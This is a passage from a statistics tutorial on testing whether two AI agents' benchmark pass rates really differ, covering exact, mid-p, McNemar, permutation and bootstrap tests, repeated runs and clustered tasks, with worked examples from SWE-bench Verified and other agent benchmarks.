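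These probabilities depend on the priors. Under independent uniform priors, a 60-point gap is quite plausible and exactly equal rates have zero probability. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Patricia Altham, who showed that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis with much harsher priors, under which one agent always passes and the other always fails. If the priors are that D always fails and E always passes, the probability that E is better is 3.05%, exactly the probability that Fisher's test gives for all five passes going to D.

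### Why the methods disagree about five passes against none

The table sets the two cases side by side.

| Method | A and B (96 and 81 of 300) | D and E (5 and 0 of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| z-test, two-sided p | 0.18 | 0.024 |
| Fisher's test, two-sided p | 0.21 | 0.061 |
| Fisher's test, mid-p version | 0.18 | 0.030 |
| Newcombe's 95% interval | −2.3 to 12.2 points | 0.1 to 5.7 points |
| Probability that the first agent is better (uniform priors) | 91% | 98.5% |

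No method finds a significant difference between A and B. For D and E, the z-test is significant at the 5% level and Newcombe's interval excludes zero, but Fisher's test is not significant.

Fisher's test gives a larger p-value mainly because it treats the total number of passes as fixed. If two equally good agents pass five tasks between them, one of them gets all five 6.1% of the time, and that is Fisher's p-value. But the total could have been different. With four passes or fewer, no split gives a z as large as the observed 2.25. With six, seven or eight, z is that large only if one agent gets every pass, which has a probability of 3.0%, 1.5% and 0.7% respectively. Averaged over all possible totals, the probability of a z this large is at most about 2.5%, which is the p-value from Barnard's test with z as its measure. The z-test's 0.024 is therefore not an artefact of the normal approximation.

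Boschloo's test is also valid, but its p-value for the same data is just over 0.05. The largest sum in step 3 now comes from common pass rates near 50%, which are far too high for two agents with five passes in 400 attempts. A refinement by Roger Berger and Dennis Boos searches only the common rates inside a very wide confidence interval, such as a 99.99% interval, and adds the remaining 0.01% to the p-value. This lowers Boschloo's p-value to about 0.04.

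Such disagreements also arise with real agents. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) reports results on 35 tasks that involve setting up a program-analysis tool and running it on an open-source project. The paper's own agent passed 33 tasks and the best existing agent passed 27. From these totals, the z-test gives p = 0.040 and Fisher's test gives p = 0.084. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 33.8 percentage points.

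D is probably better than E, but the evidence is moderate, and D's advantage is most likely under six points. A stronger conclusion would depend on the result of a single task. If E had passed one task, the z-test would give p = 0.10, and if D had passed six, Fisher's test would give p = 0.030. Task-by-task results would add nothing, because E passed no tasks, so D's five passes are all on tasks that only D passed. Stronger evidence would require more tasks or more runs.

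Fay and Hunsberger conclude that no method has every desirable property, and their examples show that results near the significance threshold can be erratic. One exact test gives p = 0.0496 for 5 successes in 9 against 7 in 7. Changing the second group to 8 in 8 should strengthen the evidence, but it raises the p-value to 0.051. An analyst should therefore choose the test before seeing the totals, because picking the smallest of several p-values afterwards removes the limit on false positives that each test guarantees on its own.

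### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Readers often check whether the two agents' 95% intervals overlap instead of running a test. If both agents have the same standard error, SE, the intervals overlap unless the gap exceeds 1.96 × 2 SE. But the standard error of the difference is √2 SE, so the gap is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 × √2 SE, a threshold about 29% lower. Requiring that the intervals not overlap is therefore equivalent to requiring a z of 2.77, which corresponds to a Type I error rate of about 0.6%.

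Suppose A had passed 106 of the 300 tasks instead of 96. Its Wilson interval would be 30.1% to 40.9%, which still overlaps B's interval of 22.3% to 32.3%, but the z-test would give p = 0.028. Against B's 81 passes, A needs a lead of 23 tasks for the z-test to be significant and 32 tasks for the intervals not to overlap.

Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* agree with the algebra. In a typical set of 10,000 comparisons, 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time and 84% intervals overlapped 95.4% of the time, so checking whether 84% intervals overlap comes close to a 5% test. For charts that show 95% intervals, Cumming (2008) gives a rule of thumb in *Inference by eye* that p is about 0.05 when the intervals overlap by half of one arm, the distance from an estimate to the end of its interval. Both rules assume independent samples.

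Requiring the two agents' intervals not to overlap is too strict a test, so separate intervals are good evidence of a difference, but overlapping intervals don't show whether the agents differ. Checking whether one agent's pass rate falls outside the other's interval is too lenient. With equal standard errors, that check finds a difference between equally good agents about 17% of the time.

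## How should agents run on the same tasks be compared?

When two agents attempt the same tasks once each, tasks that both pass or both fail don't affect the gap between their totals. The gap comes entirely from the discordant tasks, which one agent passes and the other fails. In the running example, 45 of the 300 tasks are discordant, and they split 30–15 in A's favour, giving A its whole lead of 15 tasks. Tests that use the discordant counts give p-values between 0.025 and 0.037, whereas the z-test on the totals gave 0.18.

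### McNemar's test

Let b be the number of tasks that only A passes and c the number that only B passes. Each agent's true pass rate is the probability that both agents pass a task plus the probability that only that agent passes it. The first probability is the same for both agents, so their pass rates are equal exactly when a discordant task, meaning one that only one agent passes, is as likely to favour A as B. Under the null hypothesis of equal pass rates, given b + c discordant tasks, b therefore follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability ½. This distribution doesn't depend on the unknown common pass rate, which complicates every test based on the agents' total passes.

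Quinn McNemar proposed a test on this basis in 1947. Its exact form adds up the binomial probabilities of splits at least as uneven as the observed one:

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) (½)ᵇ⁺ᶜ, summed over i from 0 to the smaller of b and c.

If b = c, the p-value is 1. For 30 against 15, it is 0.036.

The chi-squared form replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve. Under the null hypothesis, b has mean (b + c)/2 and standard deviation √(b + c)/2, so

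z = (b − c)/√(b + c), and χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c).

Analysts compare χ² to the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. In the example, χ² is 15²/45 = 5 and p = 0.025. A version with a continuity correction subtracts 1 from |b − c| before squaring, which gives p = 0.037, close to the exact test's result.

The mid-p form, as with Fisher's test, counts only half the probability of the observed result:

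mid-p = exact p − C(b + c, b) (½)ᵇ⁺ᶜ.

This gives 0.036 − 0.010 = 0.026. (When b = c, the mid-p value is 1 minus half the probability of the observed split.)

All four versions are only just significant at the 5% level. If B had passed one of the 30 tasks that only A passed, and A had failed it, the split would be 29 to 16, and the p-values would be 0.053 for the chi-squared form, 0.072 for the exact form and 0.054 for mid-p.

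Two agents can have different abilities even when the p-value is large. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical agents for bias, points out that the test can miss opposing effects that cancel out. For example, if A alone passes 40 database tasks and B alone passes 40 web tasks, the p-value is 1.

The coin-toss argument treats tasks as draws from a wider population. On a fixed suite, agents with equal average pass rates may still have different pass probabilities on individual tasks. The variance of the lead, b − c, is then the expected number of discordant tasks minus Σ(p_Ai − p_Bi)², where p_Ai and p_Bi are the agents' pass probabilities on task i. The test leaves out the subtracted term and so overstates the variance, which makes it conservative for comparing the agents on that suite.

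### Where the gain over the unpaired test comes from

Miller reaches nearly the same result from the standard error. Let dᵢ be A's mark on task i minus B's, so that it is 1, 0 or −1, and let d̄ be the average difference. The paired standard error is

SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ),

which can also be calculated from the two separate standard errors and the correlation r between the agents' marks:

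SE = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r SE_A SE_B ).

For A and B, r is 0.65 and the standard error of the gap is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.7 without the last term. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.6 to 9.4 points, and z is 2.25, compared with 2.24 from McNemar's test. The z values differ slightly because McNemar's test calculates the variance assuming the true gap is zero.

A leads by 15 tasks in both analyses. The unpaired z-test compares that lead with a standard deviation of 11.2 tasks, while McNemar's test compares it with a standard deviation of 6.7. To match the precision of McNemar's test using separate sets of tasks, testers would need more than 800 tasks per agent instead of 300.

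Miller shows that this gain depends on the same tasks being hard for both agents. A sample with many hard tasks lowers both scores, so most of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Random variation between attempts at the same task does not cancel, because it is independent for the two agents.

The gain from pairing can therefore be large or absent for the same published totals. If A and B had passed only 26 tasks in common, about the number expected for unrelated agents, 70 tasks would favour A and 55 would favour B. Then z would be 15/√125 = 1.34, the same as in the unpaired test. The exact p-value would be 0.00006 if A had passed all 81 tasks that B passed and 15 more, and 0.29 if they had passed no tasks in common.

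*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) stresses that pairing requires both agents to have attempted the same tasks in the same state, with the same scoring. It also warns against choosing the pairs after looking at the results, which could easily happen when some runs crash and an analyst drops the affected tasks for both agents. A rule fixed in advance that counts crashes as failures avoids this problem.

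Attempts by two agents can be paired even if they share only the task. Ding and Do chose Fisher's test because their two set-ups were separate episodes, but shared task difficulty is enough to create covariance between the results. McNemar's test would therefore also have been valid, and usually more powerful. The difference for Qwen3-32B, which had three passes in one set-up and none in the other, would still not have been significant (exact McNemar p = 0.25).

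### How many discordant tasks are enough?

If all m discordant tasks favour the same agent, the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × (½)ᵐ. This is 0.0625 for five tasks and 0.031 for six, so the exact test cannot reject at the 5% level with fewer than six discordant tasks, however many tasks the benchmark has. The chi-squared form gives p = 0.025 for a 5–0 split, as it does for 30–15, because χ² is 5 in both cases. It gives p = 0.046 for a 4–0 split, although two equally good agents that differ on four tasks will split 4–0 in one direction or the other 12.5% of the time.

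In the earlier comparison, agents D and E had different results on five tasks, and the same agent passed all five. Pairing barely changes the p-values. The exact paired test gives 0.0625, compared with 0.061 from Fisher's test. A test using Miller's paired standard error gives 0.024, the same as the z-test, and both rely on a normal approximation.

With more discordant tasks, the winner can lose some of them and the difference can still be significant. The least lopsided splits that are significant in the exact test are 9–1 for 10 discordant tasks, 12–3 for 15, 15–5 for 20, 18–7 for 25 and 30–15 for 45. The running example is therefore right at the limit.

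Discordant tasks can be scarce even on a large benchmark, especially when one agent is a modified version of the other. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an added review step raised passes on SWE-bench Verified from 407 to 413. Eight tasks went from fail to pass and two from pass to fail, so only 10 of the 500 tasks were discordant, and the exact p-value is 0.109.

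The table shows how the four forms behave for the splits discussed here.

| Discordant split | Chi-squared | Continuity-corrected | Exact | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 8–2 | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.109 | 0.065 |
| 18–8 | 0.0499 | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.052 |
| 30–15 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.026 |

A common rule is to use the exact form when there are fewer than 25 discordant tasks and the chi-squared form otherwise. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) cites this threshold to justify using the exact test. The robotics paper *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) follows the whole rule and applies the continuity correction to the chi-squared form. The threshold is a convention, and *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* sets it at 20 instead, using the mid-p form below that.

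The switch from the exact test to the chi-squared test at 25 discordant tasks is arbitrary and can give inconsistent results. A 17–7 split has 24 discordant tasks, so the rule requires the exact test, which gives p = 0.064. An 18–8 split has 26, and the uncorrected chi-squared test gives p = 0.0499. Under the rule, 18–8 is therefore significant and 17–7 is not, although 18–8 is the weaker evidence when either test is used for both splits. The continuity correction avoids this inconsistency because it approximates the exact test. But a computer runs the exact test in no noticeable time at any count, so there is no longer a reason to switch.

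### Exact or mid-p?

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue against ever using the exact test. They calculated Type I error rates for 9,595 scenarios, which combined 10 to 100 pairs with different success rates and degrees of dependence. They enumerated every possible result, so the error rates contain no simulation noise. They also included an unconditional exact test, which, like Barnard's test, does not treat the discordant count as fixed.

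Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, tested larger samples by simulation. He simulated pairs of models answering 500 questions, with 1,500 trials for each of five combinations of pass rate (from 50% to 90%) and correlation. To measure power, he set the true gap between the models to the size at which the standard formula predicted 80% power.

| Test | Average Type I error, 10–100 pairs | Highest Type I error, 10–100 pairs | Pairs for 80% power, 15-point gap | Median power, 500 questions |
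|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 4.3% | 5.37% | 103 | 79% |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.57% | 114 | 76% |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.67% | 113 | 76% |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 104 | 79% |
| Unconditional exact | 3.7% | 4.95% | 106 | – |
| Paired bootstrap | – | – | – | 79% |

The last column comes from Kotawala and the others from Fagerland and colleagues, whose sample sizes are averages over several scenarios, partly extrapolated.

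The exact test's error rate is low for the same reason as Fisher's, but the fixed total here is the number of discordant tasks. The chi-squared test's error rate can exceed 5% for a particular total. It is 7.6% with 26 discordant tasks and 3.6% with 45. But testers can't know in advance how many discordant tasks they will get, and the rate averaged over the possible numbers stays close to 5%. The average exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios Fagerland and colleagues examined, though never by more than 0.37 percentage points. The mid-p test's error rate never exceeded 5% in those scenarios, although no theorem guarantees this.

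These scenarios stop at 100 pairs, and their paired results are less dependent than those of many agents. The odds ratio (the product of the two concordant counts divided by the product of the two discordant counts) was at most 10 in the scenarios but is about 28 for A and B. These limits matter less than they might seem to, because when the null hypothesis is true, the error rate depends only on the number of tasks and the probability that a task is discordant. For example, 300 tasks with 15% discordant behave much like 100 tasks with 45%.

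Kotawala's results support the same ranking of the tests. All five had Type I error rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. The simulation error was about 0.6 points, so these deviations are not evidence that any of the tests is badly calibrated. The exact and continuity-corrected tests lost about three points of power at the median. In the worst combination, they fell about 10 points below the 80% target, while the others fell 5 or 6 points below it.

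Mid-p is therefore the better default for comparing two agents, for the same reason that tests without a fixed total are preferable for unpaired data. The exact test is still sensible when a false claim would do serious harm or when readers will distrust a test without a guarantee. It requires moderately more tasks, roughly 9% in the calculation above. Whichever test is used, the discordant counts should appear next to the p-value, as in Ding and Do's paper, so that readers can recompute the other versions and see how few tasks the result depends on.

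### Permutation and bootstrap tests

A paired permutation test swaps the two agents' labels at random within each task and recalculates the pass-rate gap many times. The p-value is the share of these random gaps that are at least as large as the observed one. For pass/fail results, swapping the labels only matters on discordant tasks, where it reverses which agent passed. Each discordant task is equally likely to favor either agent under random swapping, so a permutation test that covers every possible swap is equivalent to the exact McNemar test.

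Permutation tests are more useful for graded scores, where McNemar's test does not apply. *Autorubric* (2026) compares two research agents, Gemini DeepResearch and OpenAI DeepResearch, on 65 questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, Gemini's agent led by 0.073 and the permutation test gave p = 0.003. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the lead was 0.039 and p was 0.22. The test accounts for chance in the scores but not for the choice of grader. The sign test is a simpler option that counts on how many tasks each agent scores higher and ignores the size of each difference. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) uses it because the paper's hypothesis concerns the direction of the effect.

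A permutation test can also swap the two agents' labels for a whole group of related tasks at once. *FDE-Bench* (2026), on configuring software environments, has 14 families of similar tasks, so a computer can go through all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to assign the labels. Gemini 3.6 Flash differed significantly from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (p = 0.0015) but not from Claude Sonnet 5 (p = 0.59).

The paired bootstrap works like the bootstrap for a single pass rate, but it resamples whole tasks, keeping both agents' results for each, and recalculates the gap in pass rates. If the observed gap is positive, twice the share of resampled gaps at or below zero serves as a p-value. For A and B, this gives about 0.03, similar to the other tests' results.

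The bootstrap is misleading when few tasks are discordant. For D and E, a resampled gap cannot be negative, because no task in the data favours E. It is zero only if a draw of 200 tasks misses all five discordant ones, which happens with probability 0.975²⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The two-sided bootstrap p-value is therefore 0.013, about a fifth of the exact test's 0.0625. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, uses the exact McNemar test for this reason on a dataset with one run per item. The 114 comparisons on that dataset had a median of 18 discordant items, and 20 of the comparisons had fewer than 10. The bootstrap did well in Kotawala's simulations because 500 questions at those pass rates produce at least dozens of discordant results.

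### What the tests find on agent benchmarks

In some published comparisons, the choice between the exact and chi-squared forms of McNemar's test determines whether a difference is significant. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models read 126 failed agent runs and name the step at which each run went wrong. They chose the exact form because, at their discordant counts, the two forms gave p-values on opposite sides of 0.05. GPT-5.5 found the right step in 57 runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 42. If 34 runs were solved only by GPT-5.5 and 19 only by Llama, this difference would have a p-value of 0.039 under the chi-squared form and 0.053 under the exact form.

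Zhao and colleagues do not rank the top eight models, whose scores run from 33% to 45%. Only 3 of the 28 pairwise bootstrap intervals for these models exclude zero, and about one in 20 would do so by chance even if all eight were equally good. Significance can also be unclear on a far larger test. For one pair of models on 10,042 questions, Kotawala reports p = 0.049 from the chi-squared form of the test and 0.054 from the exact form, which fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold.

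However, the different versions of McNemar's test often all agree. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) applied four of them to 45 pairs of conditions, and each found 27 significant differences.

No form of the test would separate the top agents on SWE-bench Verified. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the task-by-task results behind the public leaderboard. The two leading agents each pass 396 of the 500 tasks. Both pass the same 378 and both fail the same 86. The other 36 tasks are discordant, and each agent passes 18 of them. Among the top 30 agents, the exact test found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs of neighbours, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. The median pair was one task apart and had 61 discordant tasks. With that many discordant tasks, an agent needs a lead of 17 for the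 difference to be significant.

The same test finds differences when they are larger. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider spread of scores, Liu and colleagues found significant differences between 14 of 23 pairs of neighbours. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) ran eight code-review agents on 265 tasks. The top four did not differ significantly from one another, but each differed from every lower-ranked agent with a p-value below 0.001.

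Pairing may not help at all on a small benchmark with low pass rates. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) reports a test of three agents on the same 70 consulting assignments. A response counted as acceptable only if it met strict thresholds on expert ratings and automatic checks. OpenAI's o3-deep-research produced 11 acceptable responses, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 9 each.

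| Pair | Both acceptable | Only the first | Only the second | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and Claude | 1 | 10 | 8 | 0.815 |
| o3 and Gemini | 3 | 8 | 6 | 0.791 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.000 |

No difference between any two agents was statistically significant. o3 and Claude had 18 discordant assignments, where one succeeded and the other failed. Significance would have required a 14–4 split of these, a gap of 14 percentage points in pass rate. Both agents succeeded on only one assignment, about the 1.4 expected if their successes were independent (11 × 9/70), so their results lacked the covariance that helped in the comparison of A and B.

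The strict pass mark also discarded information. On a combined score from 0 to 100, o3 led Claude by 22.9 points. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each difference, gave p = 0.001 after correction for multiple comparisons. About half of that lead comes from a rule that sets a response's score to zero if the expert gives it a zero on any criterion. Asthana and colleagues found a clear difference in how badly the agents fail, but no clear difference in how often they produce work a client could use.

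## How should repeated runs and related tasks be counted?

The paired tests described so far use one attempt per agent at each task and treat the tasks as unrelated. But testers often run an agent three, five or ten times on each task, and many benchmarks take several tasks from the same code repository or template. In both cases, there are more results than independent pieces of evidence. Five attempts at one task give less information about an agent than one attempt at each of five tasks, and five tasks from one repository can give less than five from different repositories.

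### Which tasks, and how lucky the run

Let pᵢ again be the agent's probability of passing task i. Miller splits the variance of a pass rate into a part that comes from the choice of tasks and a part that comes from luck on each attempt. If the agent attempts each of n tasks K times, then

Var(pass rate) = [Var(pᵢ) + E(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/K] / n.

Var(pᵢ) measures how much the tasks vary in difficulty for this agent, and E(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) is the average variance of a single attempt at a task. When K = 1, the two add up to p̄(1 − p̄), the binomial variance. Adding tasks shrinks the contribution of both terms, but adding runs per task shrinks only that of the second, which comes from chance variation between attempts.

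In Miller's example, pᵢ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so Var(pᵢ) is 1/12 and the variance of an attempt at a given task averages 1/6. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the total variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. Unlimited attempts would cut it by only two thirds. Going from four attempts to six requires 50% more attempts and narrows the confidence interval by about 6%.

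Real agents can be far more consistent than this. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of 50 computer-use tasks, the Astra model passed 42 tasks in all five runs, 2 tasks in four runs and 6 tasks in none. Differences between runs of the same task account for only about 7% of the variance in those results, so using five runs instead of one lowers the standard error only from 4.7 percentage points to 4.6. The coding agent in *AgentLens* (2026) was less consistent. It ran five times at each of 32 test points, passing 15 every time, failing one every time and getting mixed results on the other 16. The testers had picked a mid-range model to expose such variation.

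*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used 64 attempts per question on GAIA to measure the intraclass correlation ρ, which here is the share of variance that lies between questions. On the hardest questions, ρ was 0.30 for GPT-4o with web search, so 70% of the variance came from chance differences between attempts at the same question. For GPT-5, ρ was 0.63 on the same questions and 0.77 on the easiest ones.

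With a fixed budget of attempts, testers should generally use as many different tasks as they can. The error from random variation between attempts at the same task depends only on the total number of attempts, while the error from the choice of tasks shrinks with every task added. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of 10 tasks. Once testers have used every task in the benchmark, which happens quickly with 89 or 300 tasks, they can only add more runs.

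### Ten runs of the same agent

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 configurations (three models, each in two scaffolds and at two settings) on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each configuration ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. A gain of two or three points between two single runs can therefore easily be due to chance.

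One of the two settings was a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word), and at 0 the model should always choose the most probable one. Results still varied at 0. For Qwen3-32B in the simpler scaffold, the standard deviation was 0.7 points at the usual temperature and 1.2 points at 0. Small rounding differences in parallel computation can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses, and the agent's later steps all build on that choice. On one Django task, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory produced a working repair.

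Lowering the temperature can also change the agent's ability. In the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview passed 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller advises against using temperature to reduce noise, partly because it can turn random variation between runs into fixed differences between tasks. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions, and more runs cannot reduce that variance.

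Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that each agent needs 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)² runs, rounded up, for 80% power at the 5% level. Here σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and Δ is the true difference between the agents.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

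These numbers apply to a fixed set of 500 tasks. The formula has no term for variation due to the choice of tasks, so it implies that enough runs can detect any difference, however small. That is true for SWE-bench Verified itself but not for software repair in general. The smallest entries also assume that the tester already knows σ, which cannot be estimated from one run per agent.

DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold had an average pass rate of 34.4%, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. The binomial standard error for one run of 500 tasks is √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points, which includes both run-to-run variation and the choice of tasks. Since variances add, the choice of tasks, which is the missing term, contributes √(2.1² − 1.5²), or about 1.5 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the run-to-run contribution to 0.5 points, but the total standard error falls only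 from 2.1 to 1.6 points.

Pairing removes some, but rarely all, of the uncertainty due to task choice. Suppose two agents both resemble DeepSWE-preview and their pass probabilities on individual tasks are correlated at 0.8. The choice of tasks then adds about 0.95 points to the standard error of the gap. With nine runs each, a test for the wider population of tasks would detect a true two-point difference about 39% of the time, instead of the 80% in the table. Unlimited runs would raise that to only 56%.

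The standard deviation of ten run totals is a rough estimate. If the totals follow a bell curve, a measured value of 1.5 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.7. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends instead measuring how much the attempts at each task vary and averaging that over tasks. In a simulation with 100 questions and five attempts at each, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller than that of an estimate from the five totals.

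Run-to-run noise mostly affects the order of agents with similar scores. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), on making programs run faster, reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points for eight agents over three rounds. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only agents with close scores swapped places.

### Average within tasks, then test

When two agents have several runs on the same tasks, the analyst should first reduce the attempts at each task to one number.

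1. For each task, calculate the share of A's attempts that passed and the share of B's attempts that passed.
2. Subtract B's share from A's to get a difference dᵢ.
3. Test whether the average of the n differences is zero.

Miller's paired standard error works unchanged for the third step. A permutation test also works if it swaps the agents' labels for all attempts at a task together, which reverses the sign of dᵢ. A bootstrap should resample whole tasks with all their attempts. McNemar's test no longer applies, because the differences can now be fractions.

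This procedure answers the population question. The spread of the differences already contains both the choice of tasks and the remaining luck, so the analyst does not need to add anything for the number of runs. For the fixed-suite question, only variation within tasks counts. The standard error of the gap is then

SE = (1/n) √( Σ (s²_Ai/K_A + s²_Bi/K_B) ),

where s²_Ai and s²_Bi are the sample variances of the agents' marks on task i, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts. *RecurSciBench* (2026) uses the single-agent version of this formula. It reports that a research agent called EvoScientist scored 0.505 ± 0.006 before a round of self-improvement and 0.509 ± 0.004 after it. Those margins describe repeat runs on the same tasks and would be too narrow for new ones.

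The common mistake is to pool repeated runs as if they were independent. Suppose A and B each attempt the 300 tasks five times, A's average lead is still five points, and the variance of a single attempt at a given task averages 0.05 across tasks for each agent. An analyst might pair A's first attempt at each task with B's first, the second with the second and so on, and treat the results as 1,500 independent pairs. If each run splits 30–15 as before, the pooled discordant pairs split 150–75.

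| Analysis | Standard error of the lead | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each | 2.2 points | 2.25 | 0.024 |
| Five runs, averaged within tasks | 1.5 points | 3.3 | 0.0009 |
| Five runs, pooled as 1,500 pairs | 1.0 point | 5.0 | 0.0000006 |

The pooled result is wrong because it treats every repeated run as entirely new evidence. If both agents were deterministic, their second to fifth runs would repeat the first exactly and the testers would learn nothing from them, yet the split would still grow from 30–15 to 150–75 and χ² from 5 to 25. A and B are not deterministic, so their extra runs do add some information, but much less than pooling implies. With this much variation between runs, a pooled test at the 5% level would find a difference between equally good agents about 20% of the time.

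*EpiBench* (Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mistake of treating repeated attempts at a task as independent. It gave 16 agents three attempts at each of 106 data-analysis tasks in epigenomics, the study of how cells regulate their genes. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in a scaffold called Pi, passed 143 of its 318 attempts, or 45.0%. The 95% interval calculated from the 106 task averages was 36.3% to 53.7%. Pooling the attempts would have given a narrower interval of 39.5% to 50.4%.

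In their published counts, the agent passed 36 tasks three times, 13 twice, 9 once and 48 never. These counts also give a fixed-suite interval of 42.1% to 47.9% for further runs on the same tasks. The pooled interval is therefore too narrow for new tasks and too wide for the same tasks, as Zhou and colleagues found for programming problems. For new tasks, a single run with the same pass rate would have had a margin of about 9.5 points, and tripling the number of attempts reduced it to 8.7.

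Repeated runs help more when the agents are similar, because randomness between runs then makes up more of the variance left after pairing. Wang compared this randomness with task choice for many pairs of models and found that it usually contributed more variance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that each pass about half the problems must differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test with one attempt per problem. Either pairing or averaging many attempts lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

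Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive stages of training raised the paired z from 1.7 to 3.5. Agents built on different models will usually gain less, because different tasks are difficult for them. In the same paper, Wang calls Terminal-Bench's published intervals incorrect because they include only the variation between runs.

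The average should include every run. Reporting only the best run is selective reporting, and even a choice that looks neutral, such as the median, can shift the score. *Accelerate Bench* uses each task's median run out of three for its main results. Its weakest agent, Hy3, scores 9.8% by this method, although its three rounds scored 11.2%, 12.1% and 12.2%. The median score is probably lower because it leaves out occasional successes.

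### Tasks that share a source

Many benchmarks contain families of related tasks. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) builds 120 security tasks from 40 vulnerabilities in 25 software systems by having agents detect, exploit and patch each vulnerability. An agent that handles one system's code well has an advantage on all of that system's tasks, so the 120 results are unlikely to be independent.

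Survey statisticians measure the cost of such clusters with the design effect. If each cluster has m tasks and ρ is the intraclass correlation between tasks in the same cluster, the variance of the pass rate is larger than the independent formula implies by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The factor is 1 when ρ = 0 and m when ρ = 1, in which case each cluster counts as a single task. In general, n tasks are equivalent to n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tasks. For example, 300 tasks in 30 families of ten are equivalent to about 158 independent tasks when ρ = 0.1.

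Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster, so the same formula gives the factor by which pooling them understates the standard error. Mustahsan and colleagues give a pooled formula for confidence intervals, and the correct decomposition a few paragraphs later. With 64 attempts per question and a ρ of 0.77, the pooled standard error would be too small by a factor of √(1 + 63 × 0.77), or about 7.

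Clustered standard errors do not require the analyst to know ρ or to have clusters of equal size. The analyst adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and sums the squares:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ over clusters (Σ within cluster (dᵢ − d̄))² ).

If the deviations within a cluster tend to have the same sign, they add up to a large total and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. For a single agent's score, the same calculation uses pass marks instead of differences. When Miller applied this to results from Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on the reading test RACE-H, 1.88 times on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 3.05 times on the reading test DROP.

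### When there are few clusters

Clustered standard errors need many clusters, because the formula estimates the variance from one total per cluster. With a single cluster, the deviations from the average add up to zero, so the standard error is zero. With a handful of clusters, the standard error is usually too small. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, write that no number of clusters is safe in general. The usual method can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters of similar size and unreliable with 200 very unequal ones. They cite simulations with 201 clusters, one of which contained half the data, where a nominal 5% test rejected true null hypotheses almost 50% of the time.

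SWE-bench Verified comes close to that case, because one of its 12 repositories, the web framework Django, supplies 231 of the 500 tasks.

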